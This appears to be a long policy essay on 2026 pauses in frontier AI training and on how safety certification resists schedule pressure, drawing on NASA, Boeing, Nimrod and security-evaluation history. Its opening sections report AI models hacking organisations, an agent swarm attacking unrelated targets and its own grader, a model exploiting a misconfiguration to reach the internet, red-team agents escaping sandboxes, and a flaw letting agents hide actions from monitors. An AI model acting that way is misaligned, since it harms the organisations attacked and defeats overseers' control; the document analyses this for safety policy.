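KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company after an outside tester's misconfiguration gave it internet access. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, and Meta delayed a Muse model. Because several competitors were slowing some of their work around the same time, it is hard to tell how far any one pause set a developer back relative to its rivals.

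### Amodei's essay and the replies

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was already asking for someone to slow the race on 9 September. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at an OpenAI staff meeting.

Amodei made the case publicly on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause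 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He wants companies to do this and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. Under the other two steps of his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Some of the cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

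He also explains why he did not support a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

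Altman joined the call the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also agreed within hours. Trent is unimpressed and thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competitors. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the agreement rare but sees other forces still pushing for acceleration.

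In February, Karnofsky doubted that other companies would slow down if Anthropic did. Seven months later, the heads of Anthropic's main rivals agreed with Amodei's warning almost immediately. The political climate that had worried Karnofsky had changed, probably in large part because of the summer's incidents. But his doubt was about what companies would do, and endorsing an essay did not commit them to slowing down.

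### OpenAI's September pause

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

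OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that other companies' web software also uses. OpenAI found and fixed serious problems in eleven days, so a delay does not have to last years to improve safety.

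But nobody outside the company had to approve the restart. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

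In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure. They are arguing for shared standards, so they have a reason to emphasise the harm to OpenAI's position, though the claim may still be true. The clearest move by a competitor was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. Anthropic could not have built the model in two days, so the release was not a response to the pause. At most, the pause delayed OpenAI's response to Claude Opus 5.5.

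On 28 September, before training resumed, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's account of 30 November mentions no later release. This is the case most like a failed safety review, because OpenAI had a model ready to launch and decided that its behaviour was not good enough. But OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra, so it gave up only the value of the upgrade.

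### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft. No incident prompted the delay. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

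Anthropic gave up research effort as well as time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

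According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. If researchers improve their methods while they wait, the January run may produce a better model than the November run would have. The new model could then arrive six weeks late but be less than six weeks behind in capability.

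Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling delays to release and internal use costly. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, updates to its two strongest lines, on 9 November, so customers had new models just before the announcement.

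Outsiders cannot easily check the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent this time on later stages anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim.

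Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October before the essay appeared, is better evidence of the delay. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that some real change took place. The prospectus cannot show how much earlier the run would otherwise have begun.

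### Whether rivals matched the delays or exploited them

Google is the clearest example of a rival that kept going. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and says that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. But the first of the four came out before Anthropic disclosed its delay, and each must have taken months to develop, so the releases do not show that Google sped up because others had stopped.

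No developer is known to have matched a rival's pause. OpenAI paused because of its own incidents. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI had resumed, and the company presents it as a decision about its own standards. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, though thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access has fallen short of what both companies promised. So far, outside evaluation, which lets development continue, has spread more easily than pausing.

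OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay within hours with a proposal for the whole industry. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

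Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Karnofsky worries about rivals that would welcome a competitor's pause, but OpenAI's complaint would apply even if every rival wanted to be careful, since none could be sure about the others. Better information would help OpenAI but would not restrain a company that wanted to get ahead. The events of 2026 fit both accounts, because we can't tell from Google's releases what it would have done under a rule it could trust.

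A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The safety claim is too strong for the 2026 cases, because OpenAI's September pause led to repairs in software used far beyond the company, regardless of what its competitors did.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic's stock-market listing is a partial test of Karnofsky's prediction that if the company stopped alone, its rivals would have an advantage in raising money. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Its prospectus had disclosed the delay more than three weeks earlier, so investors who read it knew about the delay when they bought. But Karnofsky was thinking of a full stop, and this delay was only six weeks.

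Anthropic's share price after its listing is harder to interpret. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches acknowledges that they also joined MSCI's global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion. Other AI shares were also falling at the time, so the drop cannot be attributed to Anthropic's caution.

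The best evidence on capability is Amodei's own estimate that holding back Mythos lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead. The estimate is plausible, because four months is about as long as the gaps he describes between leading US developers, though he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, not counting the hold on its largest run. Anthropic's six weeks are roughly comparable, so if both companies' accounts are accurate, the delays may largely have offset each other while helping Google.

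### From six weeks to three months, and to three years

A three-month review of a finished model would resemble the Mythos hold. Judging by that case, a leading developer could probably keep its customers and its ability to raise money, but might lose most or all of its lead. It could keep developing the next model during the review. Three months without training would be worse, because the developer would also have less to release afterwards. No developer stopped all its frontier training for close to that long in 2026.

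Even the estimate for a review depends on the developer's starting position. Anthropic began the Mythos hold with a lead of several months, and it had other models to sell. A company with a single strong product and no lead would have less protection. Developers also chose these delays themselves, and a company is more likely to choose a delay that will do it little harm, which may partly explain why the 2026 delays did little harm.

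The political climate also made it easier to pause. The pauses followed a summer in which several developers' models had attacked real organisations. Johnson describes a voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections, after which the new Democratic majority in the House was due to make AI regulation a priority. With the public and politicians demanding caution, a developer could expect credit for slowing down, and a rival that openly took advantage might have damaged its own reputation. The same delay might hurt a developer more in a year when there was less demand for caution.

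A three-year delay would be nine times as long as the Mythos hold, 26 times as long as Anthropic's training delay and about 100 times as long as OpenAI's September pause. At the pace of the past two years, the lead would change about 22 times in that period. Competitors could hardly respond to OpenAI's 11-day pause, because they had planned their training runs, data centres and hiring long before. Over three years they could revise all of those plans, recruit the paused company's staff and win over its customers. The short pauses ended too soon for most of the effects that the displacement argument predicts to appear.

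The developers also controlled when their delays would end. OpenAI decided that its repairs were good enough, and Anthropic will decide in January whether to begin pretraining. Certification would give that decision to someone else, and a company waiting for it could not promise its investors, employees or customers a date.

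## Schedule pressure as a hazard that assurance is meant to resist

People who object that certification is too slow see the loss of a fixed release date as a drawback, but their critics see it as much of certification's purpose. Fixing the date first can contribute to accidents because the time left limits how much evidence the developer's staff can gather, and the developer must weigh any worrying late result against launching on time.

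The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described how schedule pressure can weaken safety standards without anyone choosing to be reckless. Engineers begin with cautious criteria for approving a flight. When they cannot finish the work in time for the scheduled launch, managers relax the criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights are still approved on time. Feynman put the resulting chance of failure at around one per cent per flight.

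### The Columbia shuttle

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traced part of the background to a date that NASA had set two years earlier. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The plan's key date was 19 February 2004, when a shuttle would carry up a section called Node 2 and complete the American core of the station. The date was realistic when NASA chose it, and managers assumed they could move it if they had to.

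By late summer 2002, delays had used up most of the slack, but NASA had not moved the date and now had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Each month, managers briefed the head of the agency on how many spare days remained before Node 2, which typically took up more than half of their slides. Headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the launch. To recover time, managers reduced the scope of some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned for staff to work through holidays. In December they still expected Node 2 to be one to two months late, so NASA was accepting extra risk for a date it would probably miss.

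Over the same months, NASA had to decide what to do about insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the spacecraft, which the design requirements did not allow. NASA recorded serious cases as "In-Flight Anomalies", which engineers had to investigate and close. In 1992, for the first time, it launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. After heavy damage in 1997, it kept another anomaly open through nine more flights while engineers tried to fix the problem, then closed it when the shedding had only returned to its usual level.

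In October 2002, foam from the ramp where the tank joins the orbiter struck one of the booster rockets. Managers had classed every earlier known foam loss from that ramp as an anomaly, but they did not do so this time. They assigned an "action" to find the cause, due after the next launch, and the due date was later postponed until after Columbia's launch as well.

The next flight had to bring home a station crew approaching their 180-day limit in orbit. A delay beyond early December would have kept them up past that limit and put the date for Node 2 at risk. At the review before launch, the manager responsible for the tank argued that the ramp's design had not changed, which was false. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of losing no foam from that area at 99%. The managers declared the foam an accepted risk and signed the certificate for flight. CAIB later calculated that the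 ramp had shed foam on about 10% of all missions, ten times the rate implied by the safety office's estimate.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam hit its left wing about 82 seconds later. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, was also preparing the next flight, and most of her questions about the strike concerned that flight. She wrote to the head of the shuttle programme that the earlier rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is". Managers decided not to request pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, or to ask the crew to inspect it. After debris badly damaged the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, mission control had told the crew to inspect the damage the next day. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

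CAIB concluded that the Node 2 deadline influenced many decisions before the launch, but said only that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers treated the two foam strikes. The ramp had been shedding foam since at least 1983, long before that deadline existed, and NASA had slowly come to regard the losses as a maintenance problem. The deadline then gave managers a strong reason not to question that view.

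*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the admiral who led the inquiry, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure while every worker reported a lot of it. Three years after the accident, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described the agency as again under dangerous pressure, this time to finish the space station by 2010. NASA had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it finished testing whether the tank was safe to fly, though managers insisted they were willing to delay the launch.

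### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike NASA, which had no competitor waiting to take over its flights, Boeing was trying to keep up with Airbus, whose A320neo threatened Boeing's best-selling model. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS.

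The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists production pressure first among five themes. Boeing tried hard to cut costs, hold the schedule and keep the production line moving. According to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), managers installed "countdown clocks" to remind staff of the deadline. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to use the new aircraft without enhanced pilot training, and it got the FAA's approval to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material.

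The same commercial aims affected how Boeing classified the software, which reduced the required evidence from the start. In June 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function that adjusts the aircraft's trim, because a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn closer attention from the FAA.

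Boeing had evidence of the danger. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers about the test, and no rule required it to. The company has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' response times were wrong, according to CBS News.

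Certification should have exposed the problem, but the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. One of them agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In 2016, someone in this group raised another concern, about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two faults that later combined in both crashes. The concern led to no adequate design change, and nobody passed it on to the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that, in some cases, FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

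Democratic staff wrote the report without their Republican colleagues, and its language about Boeing is harsh, but much of its account rests on Boeing's own documents. The report also shows that the haste did not save time in the end. Eighteen months after the second crash, the aircraft was still grounded and engineers had found further safety problems, though many people had expected a software update to return it to service quickly.

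### A safety case produced as paperwork

Critics of heavyweight assurance sometimes worry that it would produce little besides documents. Safety engineers share this worry and call the result "paper safety". In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 as the standard warning. Fourteen people died after a fire broke out in flight.

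The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger of fire. The people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the work as form-filling. An independent adviser endorsed the result without reading the contractor's reports. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about foam, because more than a hundred flights had survived it.

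The history of safety cases explains why engineers still defend them. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. In each industry, the regulator sets a goal and the company must show how it will meet that goal. Habli and colleagues say this suits industries that change quickly, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Like Buhl and colleagues, they concede that there is little firm evidence that safety cases work, and they think industries adopt them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

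### Independence, hold points and authority to stop

Assurance relies on four main protections against deadline pressure. Independent assessors judge the evidence, and they should lose nothing if the launch slips. Work cannot pass a hold point until a named person or body has accepted the evidence for that stage. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. Someone must have the authority to stop the work and be able to use that authority without ruining their career. Each of these protections existed in some form at NASA, at Boeing or in the Nimrod programme, and the accidents there show how each can fail.

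| Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Independent assessors | NASA's own safety office produced the 99% estimate; Boeing employees acted for the FAA; the Nimrod adviser did not read the reports |
| Hold points | NASA stopped treating an open foam anomaly as a reason to wait, then stopped recording the loss as an anomaly |
| Burden of proof on the developer | NASA and the Nimrod team accepted past flights as proof of safety |
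| Authority to stop | Nobody at NASA wanted to be the person who said the date was impossible; in a draft FAA survey, 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why staff do not report problems |

The protections depend on each other. NASA's review before each flight was a hold point, and the participants discussed the foam. But they had no engineering analysis, and nobody insisted on one. A strict burden of proof would have required that analysis before the flight. An independent assessor might then have noticed that the design had changed. But without the authority to stop the launch, the assessor could only have recorded an objection.

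A hold point worked better in May 2021, when the FAA refused to begin certification flights on the 777-9. The manufacturer and regulator were the same as for the MAX, and Boeing was still under commercial pressure, but the FAA had become willing to say no after two crashes and a great deal of public criticism.

A frontier developer could have hold points before a large training run, before its own staff start using a new model, and before release. At present the developer usually decides whether to proceed at each one, and outside testers may get only a few days with a model. OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's own staff can sometimes stop a launch, but the company was free to go ahead with it.

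### Assurance from the start of development

Feakins and colleagues argue that assurance should happen throughout a project, so these protections should not add a long wait at the end. In established practice, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design. They also test it, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but passing the tests is not enough for them to declare it safe.

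Much of the work on safety cases for AI, including an influential framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that a developer following this approach ends up arguing that a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. They would rather see evidence that the developer considered each hazard before and during training.

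Their example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer first finds that this ability comes partly from the training data. It can remove only some of the relevant material because there is so much data, so it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It then adds further safeguards because this training is imperfect. A named "risk owner" must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or needs more work. The developer records all of this in a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what it has done about each.

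Feakins and colleagues do not discuss release schedules, but their argument implies that starting assurance early would shorten release delays. Suppose assuring a model takes 16 weeks of work, only four of which require the finished model. If the developer leaves everything to the end, the release slips by 16 weeks, about twice the usual gap between OpenAI's models. If it does the other 12 weeks of work while planning and training the model, the release slips by four. Similarly, NuScale's first reactor review took longer partly because the company had left design work unfinished when it applied.

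The saving is probably smaller for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate the strength of a wing before anyone builds it, but a developer cannot reliably predict what a model will learn, so it has to gather more of the evidence after the model is finished. Earlier checks can also cause more disruptive delays, because a developer that finds a serious problem before a training run and has to stop loses research time as well as sales. Feakins and colleagues think the stages affect each other too much for separate safety cases to work, so assessors would need access to the company throughout development.

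### Khlaaf's criticism

In a 2023 paper, Khlaaf accused AI researchers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. She has since applied that charge to the argument from speed. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk than society tolerates from nuclear or defence systems. They think democratic institutions should decide how much risk to human life is acceptable, and that the companies have taken over those decisions.

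The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf is chief AI scientist, has extended this criticism to the power supply for AI. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf, examines attempts to license reactors faster so that they can supply data centres. It objects to loosening nuclear safety rules in the name of the AI race, and to proposals to have generative AI draft the licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the value of licensing lies in the work of understanding the plant, and that the drafting proposals mistake it for the production of documents. The same error lay behind the Nimrod safety case, and generative AI would let people repeat it faster.

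Khlaaf thinks the pace of AI is already wearing down nuclear standards in the nuclear industry itself, where the 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors is one sign of the general hurry. This reverses the usual argument from speed, which is that AI moves too fast for those standards. Her criticism is less persuasive against the displacement argument. If a less careful rival would take the lead, the legitimacy of the careful company's standards would do little to reduce the risk. She would have to reply that companies exaggerate the race, or that governments can restrain all of them, and both are claims about politics rather than engineering.

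### Whether formal certification bends too

An obvious objection is that the 737 MAX was certified. According to CBS News, Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told reporters that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the certification compliant, "but the problem was it was compliant and people died". If a regulator with decades of experience can approve a fatal design under commercial pressure, a new AI regulator might do no better, and could lead people to trust a dangerous model by certifying it.

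The 737 MAX case is a good argument against treating a certificate as proof of safety, but a weaker one against assurance itself, because most of what went wrong was a departure from assurance. Boeing classified MCAS in a way that reduced scrutiny of it, Boeing employees stood in for the regulator, and the company did not share the most important test result. Still, defenders of certification cannot dismiss the case as certification done badly, because the incentives that weakened the FAA would also exist in AI. They would probably be stronger there, since the companies know far more about their models than any government does.

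The accidents are also a biased sample. Investigators look for schedule pressure after a disaster and usually find some, but many projects with tight deadlines end safely, and nobody holds an inquiry into those. CAIB itself said that ambitious schedules are often the sign of a healthy institution. The inquiries show how a deadline can weaken safety decisions, but not how often this happens or how much safety a developer would gain from a given amount of extra time.

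### Pressure inside Anthropic

The best testimony about such pressure at an AI company comes from Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Under the old version, an unfavourable finding about weapons or automated research could have forced the company to pause alone. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough.

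He blames the commitments. He thinks the consequences of an unfavourable finding were so severe that they distorted the risk assessment, and that removing them should make it easier to be honest. A critic can accept all of his testimony and still conclude that Anthropic should not have been judging its own models.

The older cases give some support to both readings. Recording the foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed NASA's next flight, and presenting MCAS as a new function would have meant more certification work for Boeing. In each case people avoided the label with those consequences, as Karnofsky would predict. But the protection also came from the consequences, since if NASA had honestly recorded the foam as dangerous and launched anyway, the foam would still have hit the wing. Honesty might have helped afterwards, because CAIB thought that discussing the earlier strike before the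 launch might have made managers take the later one more seriously.

Karnofsky has some evidence that disclosure alone can restrain a company. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, colleagues who proposed weakening them would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He also says that Anthropic made no unreasonable judgements under the old policy. He may well be right, but this is harder to accept on his word, because people inside an organisation are badly placed to tell whether schedule pressure is affecting them. NASA's managers sincerely believed that it was not affecting them.

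If Karnofsky is right that milder consequences encourage candour, Anthropic should have become more willing to report bad news once the consequences were milder. In November 2026 it said it had met its threshold for automated research, but it did so in a stock-market filing, where misleading investors carries a legal penalty. The disclosure fits Karnofsky's view, but it fits equally well with the critics' view that companies are most candid when they answer to an outsider.

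Independent judgement removes the motive for a favourable finding but does not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's tests and its large laboratory trial left the risk of weapons misuse unresolved, and an outside assessor would have faced the same results. The decision would then have depended on the burden of proof, and an assessor who applied the nuclear industry's would have had to withhold approval, possibly for years.

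British safety law offers a less absolute rule, which Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI. A company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Karnofsky also wants to weigh costs, aiming for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He fears that very expensive measures with modest benefits will turn people against safety work altogether. The British rule favours safety more than he does, because it still requires a measure that costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth. It would also let an assessor weigh delay against a measure's benefits without letting the release date determine the decision.

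Karnofsky favours outside review, and Anthropic is trying it, but he sees practical obstacles. A company would find it hard to respond publicly to a reviewer's unreasonable judgement, because the evidence is often confidential. Many of Anthropic's staff also have friends at the nonprofits best able to do the reviews, and may become major donors to them. These are reasons for someone other than the company, such as a regulator, to choose and pay the reviewers.

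A regulator could also ease the pressure that Karnofsky describes, since much of it came from the prospect of pausing alone. If an unfavourable finding led to the same delay for every developer with a similar model, Anthropic would lose less by admitting one. It would still lose something, though. Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS even though Airbus also needed certificates for its aircraft.

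## Approving changes instead of whole products

Successive versions of a product usually have much in common, so an assessor who examined every new model from scratch would repeat a lot of work. In incremental assurance, the assessor instead examines what has changed since the last accepted version and reuses the evidence that still holds. Aviation, rail and nuclear regulators already do this for many changes to approved products.

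During the first assessment, engineers record what each claim in the safety case depends on, such as a component, a test result or an assumption about who will use the system. When a developer proposes an update, the engineers work out which of these it affects and use the records to find the claims that depend on them. They redo that part of the case and keep the rest. If a case contained 40 claims and an update altered a component that six of them relied on, the engineers would reassess those six and any others built on them. Without the records, they could not tell which claims the update left unaffected and would have to reassess all 40.

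### Security products that outran their certificates

Makers of secure computers struggled with slow approval long before AI developers did. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for evaluating operating systems. For the highest grade, A1, developers had to formally prove that a system's design was consistent with a mathematical model of security. They tried to make this manageable by building a security kernel, a small core that controls which programs can read or change which data. Evaluators could then concentrate on the kernel and the few other programs that security depended on.

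Digital Equipment, a large American computer maker, conceived a kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but began full field tests outside the company only in late 1989. By then the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. The developers had left out support for Ethernet networks to save time, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for many people sharing one machine, but much of the market had moved to individual workstations.

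The company cancelled the project in 1990, before the evaluation was complete. Lipner (2015), the manager responsible for the decision, attributes it in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* to an insufficient market. Export controls would have made the market smaller still. Development took most of the nine years, so the evaluators were not the main cause of the delay, although the standard they applied slowed the work.

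Customers did not wait for high-assurance products. Government agencies would ask for strong security when inviting bids, then waive or weaken the requirement, and were tempted by cheaper, newer systems that were less secure. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version.

Sometimes a buyer accepted the evidence without the certificate. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls working on the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between classified and less classified military networks. His team designed it for an A1 rating and expected the National Security Agency (NSA) to pay for the evaluation, but the agency was not prepared to. The NSA, which housed the centre that ran the evaluations, adopted the guard even though it never completed the process, because it found the developers' assurance argument convincing.

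Lower grades were more popular. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at any of the top three grades, and the government had begun to promote a much easier grade with the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors could meet that grade with their ordinary products, and many did. But Lipner describes evaluators demanding design documents even at this level, and vendors writing them to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide their own programmers. This is a milder form of the paperwork that safety engineers criticise in the Nimrod case.

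### The Common Criteria

An international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Under the American version, a vendor states how its product protects information, an accredited commercial laboratory tests those claims, and government validators check the laboratory's work. From July 2002, US policy required systems that handle classified information or intelligence to use evaluated products.

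The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the scheme four years later in *Information Assurance* (2006). Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten reported that the approved list did not have the latest versions, and seven that it lacked products they needed. A Cisco manager quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006) complained that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

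Much of the delay came before testing. Laboratories told the GAO that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the required documents. Testing time depended on the type of product and the level of assurance. Vendors and laboratories disagreed about how long evaluations took, because vendors counted from the day they decided to seek one and laboratories from the day they signed a contract. Vendors who kept their documents up to date could complete later evaluations faster, which is one of the benefits claimed for incremental assurance.

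The scheme was also short of validators. It had 142 products in evaluation in February 2006, up from about 20 in fiscal year 2002, but had lost about ten validators in the previous fiscal year. New validators needed 12 to 24 months of training. In October 2007 the scheme limited the kinds of product it would accept and began to queue products until validators were free, according to NIAP's *Announcements*. Vendors also had to supply a letter identifying a defence or intelligence customer.

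A vendor that upgraded an evaluated product could already ask the scheme to validate only the changes, provided that it had submitted a plan for maintaining the product. Yet the list of evaluated products was still out of date. Reviewing only the changes does not help a product that is waiting for its first approval, and the review still requires validators. If evaluated products did not include the most current technology, agencies that could not find a suitable product could ask to defer compliance, case by case.

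The GAO found benefits too. Officials said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But the scheme had no measure of its effectiveness, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. According to Lipner, outsiders who searched commercial software for vulnerabilities from the late 1990s showed that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others.

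The countries running the Common Criteria eventually stopped examining design documents in detail. They now specify a narrow set of security features for each type of product and the tests that will check them. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. The new tests are easier to repeat when a product changes, but passing them shows less about overall security, since a product can pass every test of its password controls and still have a serious flaw elsewhere.

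*US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) reports that the American list had more than 250 products in over 1,000 configurations by March 2025. Approval no longer lasts indefinitely. The scheme reviews each certificate after two years and later archives it, according to Apple's *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*. Corsec, a certification consultancy, says in *Common Criteria Updates* that a vendor extending an approval to a new version must submit its statement of security claims with tracked changes. These show the assessor how the claims have changed, but somebody still has to check whether the new code affects the claims that the vendor left unaltered.

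### The queue for cryptographic modules

Delays are still a problem for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and authenticate data. US federal agencies must use modules validated by a programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with Canada. A laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the programme, where the report joins a queue. In recent years, vendors have often waited more than a year. NIST has responded by issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of the usual five, and by trying to automate more of the process.

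A certificate covers a specific version of a module, so waiting for a new certificate can make users less safe. When a vendor repairs a security flaw, the repaired version is not the one NIST validated. An agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. In January 2025, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, adopted a policy that allows cloud providers to run patched versions of validated modules.

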